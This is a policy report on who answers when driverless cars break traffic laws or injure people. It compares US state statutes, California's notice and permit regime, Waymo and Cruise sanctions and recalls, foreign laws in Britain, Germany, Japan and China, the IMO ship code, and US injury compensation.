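| New York bill (not enacted) | The ADS | Vehicle's owner | Two counties, until July 2028; owner liable when there is no human driver |
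| Minnesota bill (not enacted) | The ADS | Authorized operator | No human driver present; state permit |

### The red light under four laws

In the earlier example, an empty robotaxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Suppose the robotaxi company owns the car, has maintained it properly and has made every filing the state requires.

Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Texas treats the software as having run the light but issues the citation to the company. The result is nearly the same in South Dakota, except that the company is responsible as the car's owner and the state may convict it. The uniform act treats the company itself as having run the light, so the software's conduct doesn't have to be attributed to anyone. That could help the cyclist in a lawsuit, because the defendant would itself have broken a traffic rule. Alabama treats the software as the operator,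 and an officer would have to look outside that section of the law to find someone to ticket.

The robotaxi company's position looks much the same in three of the four places, because it is the owner, the authorization holder and the provider. If it leases its cars from a finance company, Texas still sends the citation to the authorization holder, and the uniform act still treats the provider as the driver. But South Dakota's statute imputes the violation to the owner, now the finance company, which neither wrote the software nor sent the car out. The lease can make the robotaxi company reimburse the fine, but the charge would be against the finance company.

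### Owners who cannot change the software

The same problem is worse for an individual owner, who cannot read or repair the car's code. Suppose someone buys a car with the same software, sends it out empty to pick up a relative and is at home when it runs the light. In Texas the citation goes to the owner, because the state requires an authorization only for commercial trips. South Dakota may charge the owner, and New York's bill would have sent the owner a notice. Iowa's bill would also have made the owner liable for the cyclist's injuries.

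There are still reasons to treat the owner as the driver. The license plate identifies the owner, who already has to register and insure the car and who decided to send it out. An owner who pays for the software's mistakes can try to recover the money from the maker or buy a different car next time, but this is a slow way to get a defect fixed. A company that received a thousand tickets would notice a shared fault that a thousand owners with one ticket each might miss. The uniform act addresses consumer-owned cars directly, giving the example of an automaker that sells cars to consumers and remains the legal driver of all of them.

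Iowa's bill would have made anyone who modified the system without the manufacturer's consent liable for damage related to the vehicle's operation. If the owner had ordered the change, the owner would have been liable instead. An owner with a faulty car could therefore have waited for the manufacturer to fix it or stopped using the automation, but would have risked liability by repairing the system without the manufacturer's consent.

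### When the car hands over to a human

Some cars are designed to give control back to a person. For example, a level 3 car might signal the person to take over two seconds before a red light, then run the light when the person does not react.

Under Alabama's third condition, the software stopped being the operator when it requested help. The section allows no time for the human to respond, so a company could in principle write software that requests help just before every likely violation and is never the operator when one occurs. Nothing suggests that any company does this.

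In Texas, the software remains the operator for as long as it is running. This rule covers any vehicle with an automated driving system, including level 3 systems, but the provision on citations covers only an "automated motor vehicle," which the act defines as one capable of level 4 or 5. Texas law therefore makes the software the operator of a level 3 car but designates no one to receive its traffic tickets. New York's bill had the same mismatch, because it made the software the driver whenever it was running but made the owner liable only for a fully autonomous vehicle with no human driver.

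Minnesota's bill would have required a car with a human driver aboard to request help, wait a reasonable time and then bring itself to a "minimal risk condition," typically a safe stop at the roadside. The bill left unclear who was driving during the wait, because it treated the software as a driver only when no human driver was present.

The uniform act handles the end of automated operation best. Automated operation lasts until a human ends it by a command or some other deliberate act, so the company remains the driver even if a human ignores a request to take over or the software stops working. If a passenger grabs the wheel to avoid a collision that the system was about to cause, the drafters' comment suggests that a court may treat automated operation as continuing until the collision happens or the danger passes or grows worse. Smith's 2017 draft put a similar exception in the text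 of the law itself.

### Dirty cameras and skipped maintenance

Alabama's second condition is sensibly meant to keep a careless owner from blaming the software, but it has a strange effect when the car is empty. If a technician skips a camera calibration and the robotaxi then fails to detect a red light, the software may not count as the operator, and there is no human in the car to be the operator instead. A court could try to apply Alabama's ordinary definition of an operator to the company or the owner. An officer at the roadside cannot know whether the maintenance followed the manufacturer's instructions, so nobody can be sure who the operator was until someone has examined the records.

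Under the uniform act, the provider remains the driver however poorly the car is maintained. A separate provision requires proper maintenance, but the Uniform Law Commission concedes in its comment that it does not identify who must do the work. The state can still use the provision to revoke the registration, impound the vehicle or cite a driver or operator. If a private buyer owns the car and the manufacturer is the provider, they could dispute which of them should have cleaned the sensors.

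Minnesota's drafters would have made the authorized operator responsible "at all times" for keeping the system in full working order, with every sensor operational and unobstructed. That duty suits a fleet with its own depot. Utah leaves the matter to its agencies. Under the Utah Legislature's *Operation of motor vehicles equipped with an automated driving system* (2025), the state can revoke a vehicle's registration if the system is operating unsafely or if someone is using it unsafely.

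### Remote staff

Office staff may watch over a robotaxi that has nobody inside. They may give it guidance, such as a route around a blocked lane, or steer it themselves. The legal difference is whether they perform the "dynamic driving task," a term that most of these laws take from SAE International. It covers steering, braking, watching the road and responding to events. In Texas, and in the New York and Minnesota bills, it excludes choosing destinations and waypoints. Under those definitions, an employee who only picks a waypoint is not driving, and the software remains the operator.

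Other kinds of advice are harder to classify. Suppose the software cannot tell whether a half-hidden traffic light is red, so it asks a remote employee and drives through because the employee says it is green. Watching the road is part of the driving task, so the employee has arguably done some of the driving, and in Alabama the software might no longer be "solely responsible." Minnesota's bill defined teleoperation as remotely performing "part or all" of the driving task and banned it on public roads, except where a plan for dealing with emergency crews expressly approved it. On a strict reading, the employee's answer would have been illegal teleoperation.

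Texas requires companies to tell emergency services how to reach a "fleet support specialist" while a commercial driverless car is in operation, but it does not treat that specialist as a driver. A "human driver" in Texas must be in the vehicle, so a company cannot avoid the authorization requirement by having someone steer from an office. If the specialist takes over the steering, it is doubtful that the ADS is still running in the sense the statute requires. If it is not, neither the rule on operators nor the rule on citations applies. Utah recognizes remote drivers, at least to the extent that a car controlled by one does not count as unattended.

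Smith's 2017 draft would have required remote drivers to hold a license valid in the state, and paid remote drivers to hold a commercial license. It also counted remote driving as automated operation. Read literally, it therefore made the software the exclusive driver of a car that a person was steering, and the provider was still liable.

The commission left remote driving out of the uniform act. The act still covers a car whose software relies on a remote human for information, and the provider remains the driver. But the drafters accept that a remote human driver, even one who works for the provider, might end automated operation by taking control. The state's ordinary law then determines who is driving, and a ticket for running a red light could go to the remote employee instead of the company.

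## What happens when a driverless car breaks a traffic law?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. The department wrote on social media that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'," according to Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*. State law required officers to issue moving violations to a driver or operator. Parking tickets attach to the car, so cities could fine Waymo for stopping illegally but not for running a red light.

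States have dealt with traffic violations by driverless cars in two ways. Texas and South Dakota use the ordinary ticket but direct it to a company or the car's owner. California created the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which goes to the company behind the software and triggers a report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the agency that grants driverless permits.

### The California notice

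California's legislature provided for the notice in a 2024 law, AB 1777, but delayed it until the DMV had written rules. The DMV announced those rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Police have been able to issue notices since July 1.

An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law records the alleged violation, date, time, place and license plate on a form, and confirms that the automated driving system was engaged. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the form with the car's registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there is no stop, the officer has 72 hours to send copies to the company and the DMV.

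In California, a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance goes to the manufacturer of the driving technology, so a notice about a Waymo goes to Waymo, not the carmaker. Waymo then has 72 hours to file it with the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer asked for priority review because the driving put someone at risk. A red-light crash with a cyclist would clearly qualify for priority review. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

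The notice carries no fine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, contrasts this with the treatment of a human driver, who pays a fine for a ticket and loses their license after enough violations. The paper also says it is unclear what the DMV will do when it receives a notice. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may dispute that the violation happened.

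After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to forward a complaint about itself, and the Assembly's staff could not see how police would check that the company had done so. It is unclear how many notices police have issued since July.

A notice matters mainly because it is one of the grounds on which the California DMV can demand information from the company, including details of every similar incident, the software version and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. Under the DMV's rules, driving such as running a red light can justify a shorter deadline for the answer. A company that does not answer risks suspension. Companies also certify in their permit applications that they will update the software as necessary to improve safety.

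Unlike points on a license, notices do not trigger a sanction once they reach a set number. But the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke a permit when it has good cause to find that a company's cars pose an unreasonable risk of injury, and repeated notices about the same fault could be evidence of that risk.

### Restricting the permit

Before April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act over lesser problems. It can now also reduce a company's fleet, hours or service area, bar it from a type of road, or require a human in the car. The company normally gets 30 days' notice. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once, and the restriction stays in force while the company waits for a hearing. The DMV lifts the restriction when the company shows it has dealt with the problem.

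The DMV used this power on November 11 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding of "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. A Waymo spokesperson told Paoletto (2026) that no one was hurt in the Highway 101 incident (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

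### Penalties for blocking emergency crews

From 2028, California's SB 1246 will also impose financial penalties on a robotaxi company if its vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, October 3, 2026). Under an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, a city attorney or county counsel could sue for civil penalties of up to $5,000 or $10,000 per violation, and a violation would not be a crime. The amounts in the signed law may differ.

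Cal Cities' *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) says the bill would also require companies to warn local governments of systemwide failures, provide someone on site to help with accidents and obstructions, and make sure a stuck car can be disabled at a first responder's request.

The bill gained much of its support because of a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and dispatchers called the company 31 times, once waiting 53 minutes on hold. The bill's 30-minute threshold would leave most stops of that kind unpunished. Senator Cortese's office describes another incident behind the bill in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. A car was stranded near a grass fire in August 2025, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes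 to reach and move it, which puts even that case on the borderline.

### The Texas authorization

Texas relies on both tickets and a permit. Since May 28, 2026, companies have needed the state's authorization to run a commercial driverless service.

The Texas motor vehicle department can restrict or withdraw a company's authorization to operate driverless cars if the company does not correct a danger to the public and certify how it did so. A ticket does not require the company to explain what it changed. Tickets do not automatically lead to a suspension, though a long record of them would presumably help the department show danger.

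### Recalls: Waymo in 2026

A recall requires a safety defect, which a single violation may or may not reveal. A manufacturer that finds a defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. For driving software, the remedy is usually an update to the whole fleet, with no garage visits. The defect itself brings no fine. In California, the company must also send the DMV its defect report on the same day, and the DMV may immediately suspend the affected cars while a recall of their automated driving system (ADS) remains open.

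Waymo has issued at least four recalls this year. The first, in May, came after a car entered a flooded road. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It issued two more in November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled to them by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

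The freeway problem is the better test of what a recall achieves, because Waymo went through the process twice. Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones on May 18. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company's June recall report described more than a dozen such incursions and that it later resumed service. The November recall documents listed eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo had been satisfied enough with its corrective measures to return to the freeway, but its cars kept making the same kind of mistake.

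Waymo's remedy in November was to stop its cars from using freeways. Rivers likens this to the flood recall, in which Waymo also seems to have begun by limiting where its cars could go. Restricting the cars changes the software and protects road workers immediately, but it does not make the cars better at recognizing a closed lane or deep water. Waymo had a remedy for one of the two November problems before it filed the recall notice and was still working on the other at the end of the month. The rules therefore appear to let the DMV suspend every Waymo in California until that recall is complete, a far larger threat than its freeway order.

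After that order, Waymo also withdrew from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. It may have wanted to avoid a similar order elsewhere, been responding to the widely shared video of its car trying to pass the police, or simply judged the software unsafe. The evidence does not show which of these reasons mattered.

### Losing the permit: Cruise

In August 2023, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, won approval to carry paying passengers around the clock in San Francisco. Days later, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The California DMV's only formal sanction was to shut the service down. It did not want to do that, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

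On October 2, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash, and on October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise had allegedly paused the video of the crash before it showed the dragging, so the DMV objected to both the car's driving and the company's honesty. California's current rules allow immediate suspension for misrepresenting the safety of an automated driving system.

The penalties for misreporting came later and totaled about $2.1 million, roughly a fifth of the injured pedestrian's settlement. In 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, fined Cruise $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to federal investigators. Because these penalties were for what people at Cruise had told regulators, they gave the company a reason to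 report honestly but no direct reason to alter the car.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a collision, so that a car would stay put in cases where it would previously have pulled over. By then the fleet had stopped carrying passengers without a human driver, so the public never saw whether the new version worked at scale. Cruise never regained its California driverless permit. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024 and has since used the technology in its driver-assistance system. Suspending the permit removed the danger from the road, but it also prevented most of what could have been learned from a working fleet.

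### Which sanctions changed the software

Fines have the weakest record so far, and the best data comes from parking tickets in San Francisco. Waymo received 589 tickets there in 2024, totaling $65,065. Between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 it received 8,309, totaling $957,008, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). The rate rose from about 80 a week in 2025 to about 145 a week in 2026.

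Waymo's fleet was growing quickly, so each car may have parked no worse than before. The company told Gazetteer SF, in *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), that it was learning from its cars' mistakes. But the average ticket cost about $115, and the fines come to about five cents a trip when spread over the million or more trips a month that Waymo was making in California by September 2025. A company can treat that as a cost of doing business. Tickets for moving violations in Texas could have the same weakness if the fines are similar, although a red-light ticket at least identifies a more dangerous fault.

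Companies made some of the clearest repairs without being fined. After the December power cut, Waymo updated its software to handle dark traffic signals better. In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, another developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California after its ADS shut itself down. The software had treated a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately after the crash and later recalled the three affected vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the existing fix as sufficient. The recall therefore did not prompt the repair, though the DMV's quick withdrawal of the company's driverless permit may have added urgency.

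Permit restrictions are the measure most likely to have changed how cars drive, because the company earns nothing from the forbidden trips until it can show an improvement. For Waymo's freeway service, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The quality of that proof will matter more than the severity of the ban, since Waymo already returned to the freeway once this year with a problem it had not solved. California's notices are too new to judge, but if companies forward all of them, the DMV could see whether the same violations keep occurring after a company reports a fix.

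## How do other countries assign responsibility for driverless vehicles?

Most US states that allow driverless cars kept their traffic codes and added a rule on who counts as the driver. Britain, Germany and Japan created new legal roles for the people and companies responsible for the car, while China is considering a shorter rule that holds the carmaker responsible for traffic violations. The countries differ mainly on whether naming a company is enough or whether a particular person must also be on duty.

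### Britain: companies answer for the driving

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not treat software as a driver, but requires a vehicle to have authorization from the Secretary of State for Transport before it may drive itself on the road. To qualify, the vehicle must pass the "self-driving test" by being able to travel safely and legally with no human controlling it or watching the road in order to step in.

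In the UK, each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company that put the vehicle forward for authorisation. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that this may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two, and that it has general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. A company therefore cannot sell the car, stop updating the software and leave the owner responsible for any traffic tickets.

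The role resembles the "automated-driving provider" in the US uniform act, except that the British entity is a regulated company and not the legal driver. If its robotaxi ran a red light, the violation would be evidence that the car no longer drives legally. The government could then order the company to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorization. It could also issue a redress notice requiring the company to put right the harm its breach caused. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that this harm can be as slight as "inconvenience" or "annoyance", so a company could in principle receive a notice because its car blocked a street, even if no one was hurt.

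The Act creates a second role, the licensed operator, for "no-user-in-charge" journeys, on which nobody in the car could take over. The operator must oversee these journeys and respond to problems. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from a transport safety group, describes the operator as overseeing the parts of the journey other than driving. Suppose a taxi firm runs robotaxis bought from a carmaker. If a car hits a cyclist because the software misread the signal, the regulator would look to the self-driving entity, probably the carmaker. If the car then blocks the junction for half an hour because nobody at the taxi firm noticed, the regulator would look to the firm. A company that does both jobs, like the robotaxi company in the earlier example, would need both the authorization and the license.

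### The person in the British driving seat

Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey, and the Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". The UK Parliament's *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the part of the Act on offenses, defines this as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorized self-driving feature is engaged. That person commits no offense arising from the way the vehicle is driven, so the police cannot charge them if it speeds or runs a red light.

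The immunity covers only how the vehicle is driven. This includes its signals and lighting but excludes "the condition or qualifications of the driver", so a user-in-charge has no immunity for being drunk or unlicensed. PACTS adds that the user remains responsible for roadworthiness and maintenance, and for taking control when the car prompts them to.

The Act also covers the handover from software to human, which several American laws left unclear. The car must give a timed warning, called a transition demand. Once the human is driving again, the Act still gives immunity for offenses that result from how the car drove itself earlier, unless the person's own driving has also fallen below the standard of "a careful and competent driver". If the software hands back control at 50 miles an hour, much too close to a red light, a driver who brakes promptly and still slides over the line has committed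 no offense, but one who was slow to brake may have. In Alabama, by contrast, the software stops being the operator as soon as it signals for help.

Splitting duties between the car and its user adds a new category of person to the law, but it also makes it clear to car buyers who will be prosecuted. An injured person's compensation claim follows a separate British rule, under which the insurer pays first.

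Very little of this applies yet. The government's legislation website marks the authorization scheme and the user-in-charge chapter as prospective, meaning not in force. Carrilho's September 2026 summary for Net Zero Compare gives 2027 as the target for full implementation, which depends on detailed regulations. A separate part of the Act, on permits for passenger services, is meant to let pilot services start earlier. Until the user-in-charge chapter takes effect, a person in the driving seat in Britain has no immunity.

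### Germany: a human who can switch the car off

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow cars without drivers in operating areas that the authorities have approved. The car needs no human inside, but it does need a "technical supervisor", and the Act requires this to be a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company. The supervisor can sit in an office. The duties are specific:

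- approve or reject a maneuver that the car proposes when it cannot continue by itself
- deactivate the driving function as soon as the car signals that this is necessary
- evaluate the car's reports on its own condition and take any safety measures they call for
- contact the passengers and protect traffic when the car has put itself into a safe stop

If a broken-down truck blocks a driverless car's lane in Germany and the only way past is across a solid line, the car may not decide to cross it. It must stop safely, propose a way around and send a human supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. If the supervisor approves, the software still does the driving, and it must refuse a maneuver that would endanger people. Germany gives the supervisor a separate legal position, which avoids the American difficulty of classifying remote staff.

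The Act sets no limit on how many cars one person may supervise. Nearly all of the supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the car, so one person can look after several cars without watching each continuously. But if many cars needed help at once, as in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, a German supervisor with a large fleet could not meet the duties to every stopped car. The car's keeper must ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks, so the keeper decides how many people to employ.

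German law has long made a car's keeper strictly liable for injuries the car causes in operation, with an exception for events such as natural disasters. The keeper is whoever uses the car on their own account and controls its use, usually but not always the owner. An injured cyclist would not need to prove that an engineer was careless or that the software was defective. Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometers an hour are normally exempt from strict liability, but a 2021 law removed that exemption for vehicles that are driving themselves, such as small shuttle buses.

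Making the keeper liable also handles leased fleets better than South Dakota's rule does. A robotaxi company that leases its cars for years and runs them for its own profit would normally be the keeper, while the finance company that holds title would not. An individual who owns a driverless car would still be liable for software they cannot repair, although insurance would cover most of that liability. The supervisor is not legally the driver and owes damages only for their own carelessness. The keeper must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor.

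### Japan: a permit holder and its staff

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in 2022 to create a category called "specified automated operation", which covers level 4 driving without a driver. The change took effect in April 2023. Anyone who wants to run such a service needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that oversees the local police. The applicant, typically a transport company, submits a plan for where and when the vehicles will run and how staff will monitor them. The commission consults the local mayor before it decides.

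The permit holder must then appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or watches it remotely. As in Germany, one person may watch several vehicles.

When a driverless vehicle hits someone in Japan, the law assigns people the duties that software cannot perform. A human driver would have to stop, help the injured person and call the police, but software cannot give first aid. The remote supervisor must alert the fire service and police and send staff to the scene, and the staff must deal with the danger on the road. If the company holding the permit or its staff break the rules, the commission can order improvements or suspend or revoke the permit.

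### China: the carmaker takes the driver's place

China's 2004 traffic law was written for human drivers, and driverless services have since developed under local rules. Baidu's robotaxis began running with nobody aboard in part of Wuhan in 2022, according to *智能汽车风控全景报告* (2025), a survey of smart-car risks by the law firm Zhong Lun. On August 25, 2026, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, gave a first reading to a revision that would add nine articles on autonomous vehicles.

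Under Article 97 of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, if a car commits a violation while its automated-driving function is activated, the manufacturer or importer "shall handle the matter", in an unofficial English translation. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the country's rules, explains that the company accepts the handling of the violation, much as a driver would. A company that believes the violation had nothing to do with the function must prove it, which is sensible because the company controls most of the evidence.

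Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, describes the change as moving liability to the carmaker while a level 3 system is active, but the chapter does not mention levels. It defines an automated-driving vehicle as one that continuously performs all of the driving in place of the driver under its design conditions. This includes empty robotaxis and level 3 cars, even though a human must take over a level 3 car on request. It excludes cars with driver assistance, whose drivers remain responsible as before. These cars are far more common. Xinhua puts the penetration of level 2 functions among passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent this year, while the first level 3 cars have only begun to use public roads in designated areas.

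The rule depends on whether the function was active at the time of the violation. If a level 3 car gives up control just before a red light, the draft treats it as an ordinary car and its human as an ordinary driver. In Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, calls handover an unresolved issue and warns that carmakers could deactivate a system, or tamper with it after a crash, to escape liability. The draft lets police retrieve the car's data and requires the manufacturer to cooperate, but Zheng wants clearer rules on how long companies must keep the data and how to prevent tampering. The Chinese chapter has no equivalent of the British protection for a driver who takes over in a bad situation created by the software.

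The draft names only the vehicle's maker or importer. A Chinese carmaker that installs another firm's software would therefore answer to the police and have to recover its costs from the supplier by contract. In California, notices go to the maker of the driving technology. The Chinese approach is simpler for the police, but the firm that wrote the code would not answer to them directly.

Manufacturers would also have to get each model through a test of compliance with traffic rules before the government approved its production or import. The authorities published a draft standard for the test in September. They would also be able to order a company to suspend or recall a system that poses a safety risk.

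The chapter on autonomous vehicles imposes no duties on the person in the driving seat, and the public security ministry will later set the procedure for handling violations. Zheng told Sixth Tone that the provisions do not fully address compensation, product liability or crime. On September 7 the Supreme People's Court advised judges to decide compensation under existing law, which lets victims sue manufacturers over defects. It also advised them to order companies to hand over driving data when needed to establish the cause of a crash.

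Public comment on the revision closed on September 26, and the text was still a draft on November 21. Meanwhile, Shanghai's local measures of October 2026 require one remote safety officer per test or demonstration vehicle by default, though the city can relax this to one for every three. Companies must also send staff to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper decides how many vehicles each remote supervisor oversees.

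### Ships: the captain stays

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The master, or captain, retains overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The code applies to both remotely operated and autonomous ships, so even an autonomous ship must have a master. An advanced draft defined autonomous ships as those whose systems can control them without human assistance, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

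The master may be in a control center on land but still holds the office, according to UiT's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. To keep the master's responsibility from becoming a formality, the code expects crew on board or ashore to be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it, Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* reports. UiT's analysis treats this as the hard part, because control may be divided among crew, remote operators, software and several companies, and a master who cannot follow what the software is doing is responsible in name only. The code does not settle civil or criminal liability, or who is legally treated as having performed the software's actions.

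The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) safety code for autonomous ships is voluntary for now. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 that would take effect in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

### A company or a person

A company can repair the software in every car it has sold, and it can usually pay compensation. But making a company responsible does not ensure that someone is monitoring a car when it blocks an ambulance. Requiring a human supervisor does, but it adds a salary, and one person can watch only a limited number of machines. The supervisor may also be blamed for a decision the software made. Ship operators can afford the salary more easily than taxi operators because one vessel may carry thousands of containers, while a robotaxi carries a few passengers. Japan requires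 both a company with a permit it can lose and a supervisor with defined tasks, which costs more to run than either alone but leaves fewer gaps.

| What the rule names | Regime | Who answers | What it secures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Britain, 2024 Act (main scheme not in force) | Self-driving entity for the driving; licensed operator for journeys with no user in charge | A party that can fix the whole fleet; immunity for the person in the seat | Relies on an active regulator; two companies may dispute one crash |
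| Company | China, 2026 draft | Vehicle's manufacturer or importer | A clear addressee for police; the company must disprove its responsibility | Little protection for drivers at handover; software suppliers answer only indirectly |
| Company and human | Japan, 2022 amendment | Permit holder, with an appointed supervisor | Someone to call for help and send staff to a crash; a permit to lose | A local permit and staff for each service |
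| Human, with a liable keeper | Germany, 2021 law | Technical supervisor for set tasks; keeper for damage | A person able to stop the car; payment without proof of fault | Supervisor depends on the car's signals; keeper may be unable to fix the software |
| Human | IMO code for ships (voluntary) | Master, on board or ashore | One person in command at all times | A qualified master for a ship that can sail itself; liability left open |

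## Who compensates a person injured by a driverless car?

The robotaxi company's insurer will probably compensate the cyclist who was hit when the empty robotaxi ran a red light, probably through a settlement. How much the insurer offers depends on what the cyclist could prove in court. If a human driver had run the light, one good witness might be enough. A witness to the robotaxi crash can describe only what the car did, and in most US states the cyclist must still show that someone's carelessness or a product defect caused it.

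### Proving carelessness

A driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is usually negligent as a matter of law. Under this doctrine, called negligence per se, the victim doesn't have to argue about what a careful driver would have done. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have written several papers on how the doctrine should apply to software. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls the present position unsettled.

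Without that doctrine, the cyclist needs evidence of a careless act, and most of it is in the company's files: test results, software update histories, calibration records and earlier reports of cars misreading signals. She can demand these through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Federal crash reports may give her a starting point. Companies must usually file them within five days of learning of a crash involving an automated driving system, according to Nolo's *Who Is Liable in a Self-Driving Car Crash?* Companies can redact parts of these reports.

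She could also ask the jury to infer negligence from the crash itself. Courts allow this when that kind of accident rarely happens without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. The company controlled the car, but it could argue that even carefully built software sometimes misreads a signal.

A private owner who sent the car on an errand is harder to hold liable, unless the owner ignored a warning or an overdue repair. Some states, including New York, make owners liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with their permission. But that rule requires a negligent driver, and the car had no human driver.

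### Proving a defect

Greenberg Traurig lists the kinds of defect the cyclist might allege in a product liability claim. A faulty sensor is a manufacturing defect because that car differs from its design. An algorithm that fails to predict what pedestrians will do is a design defect, shared by every car that runs it. A maker can also be liable for failing to disclose its system's limits, though this claim helps a buyer more than a cyclist who never saw the manual.

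A faulty sensor is the easiest defect to prove, since an engineer can examine it. A design claim is much harder, because in many states the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the crash at an acceptable cost. Her experts would have to work out from the car's logs how the software classified the traffic light, then show that a different version would have stopped the car. Advocate Magazine's *Products-liability defects in collision-mitigation systems*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, covers how to prepare expert witnesses and what to focus on in discovery in similar claims over automatic braking.

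A driverless car company has several defenses. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) notes that in many states, a manufacturer generally isn't liable if it exercised reasonable care and the product met the state of the art. A company that keeps its cars and sells only rides might argue that it never sold a product. A federal court will not let the injured person use a software fix made after the crash to prove that the old version was defective.

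### Claiming on insurance

In most US states, a person injured by a driverless car can't sue the company's insurer directly. They sue the company, and the insurer runs the defense, negotiates and pays up to the policy limit. Their own health insurer may pay the hospital first and then reclaim the money from the settlement. In the dozen or so "no-fault" states, car insurance covers some medical bills regardless of who was to blame, but the injured person can usually sue for pain and suffering only if the injury is serious.

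Insurers are still working out how to cover driverless cars. Standard liability policies were not written for self-driving crashes, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), but that has begun to change. In Europe, Waymo has partnered with the insurer Allianz (Herger, *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets*, 2026). The insurance minimum matters more if the fleet belongs to a small operator with few assets, because a large company can pay for a broken leg even without insurance.

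### Verdicts and settlements with a human supervising

Most of the US court record concerns driver-assistance systems, which require a human to watch the road. The leading case arose from a crash on April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

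In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

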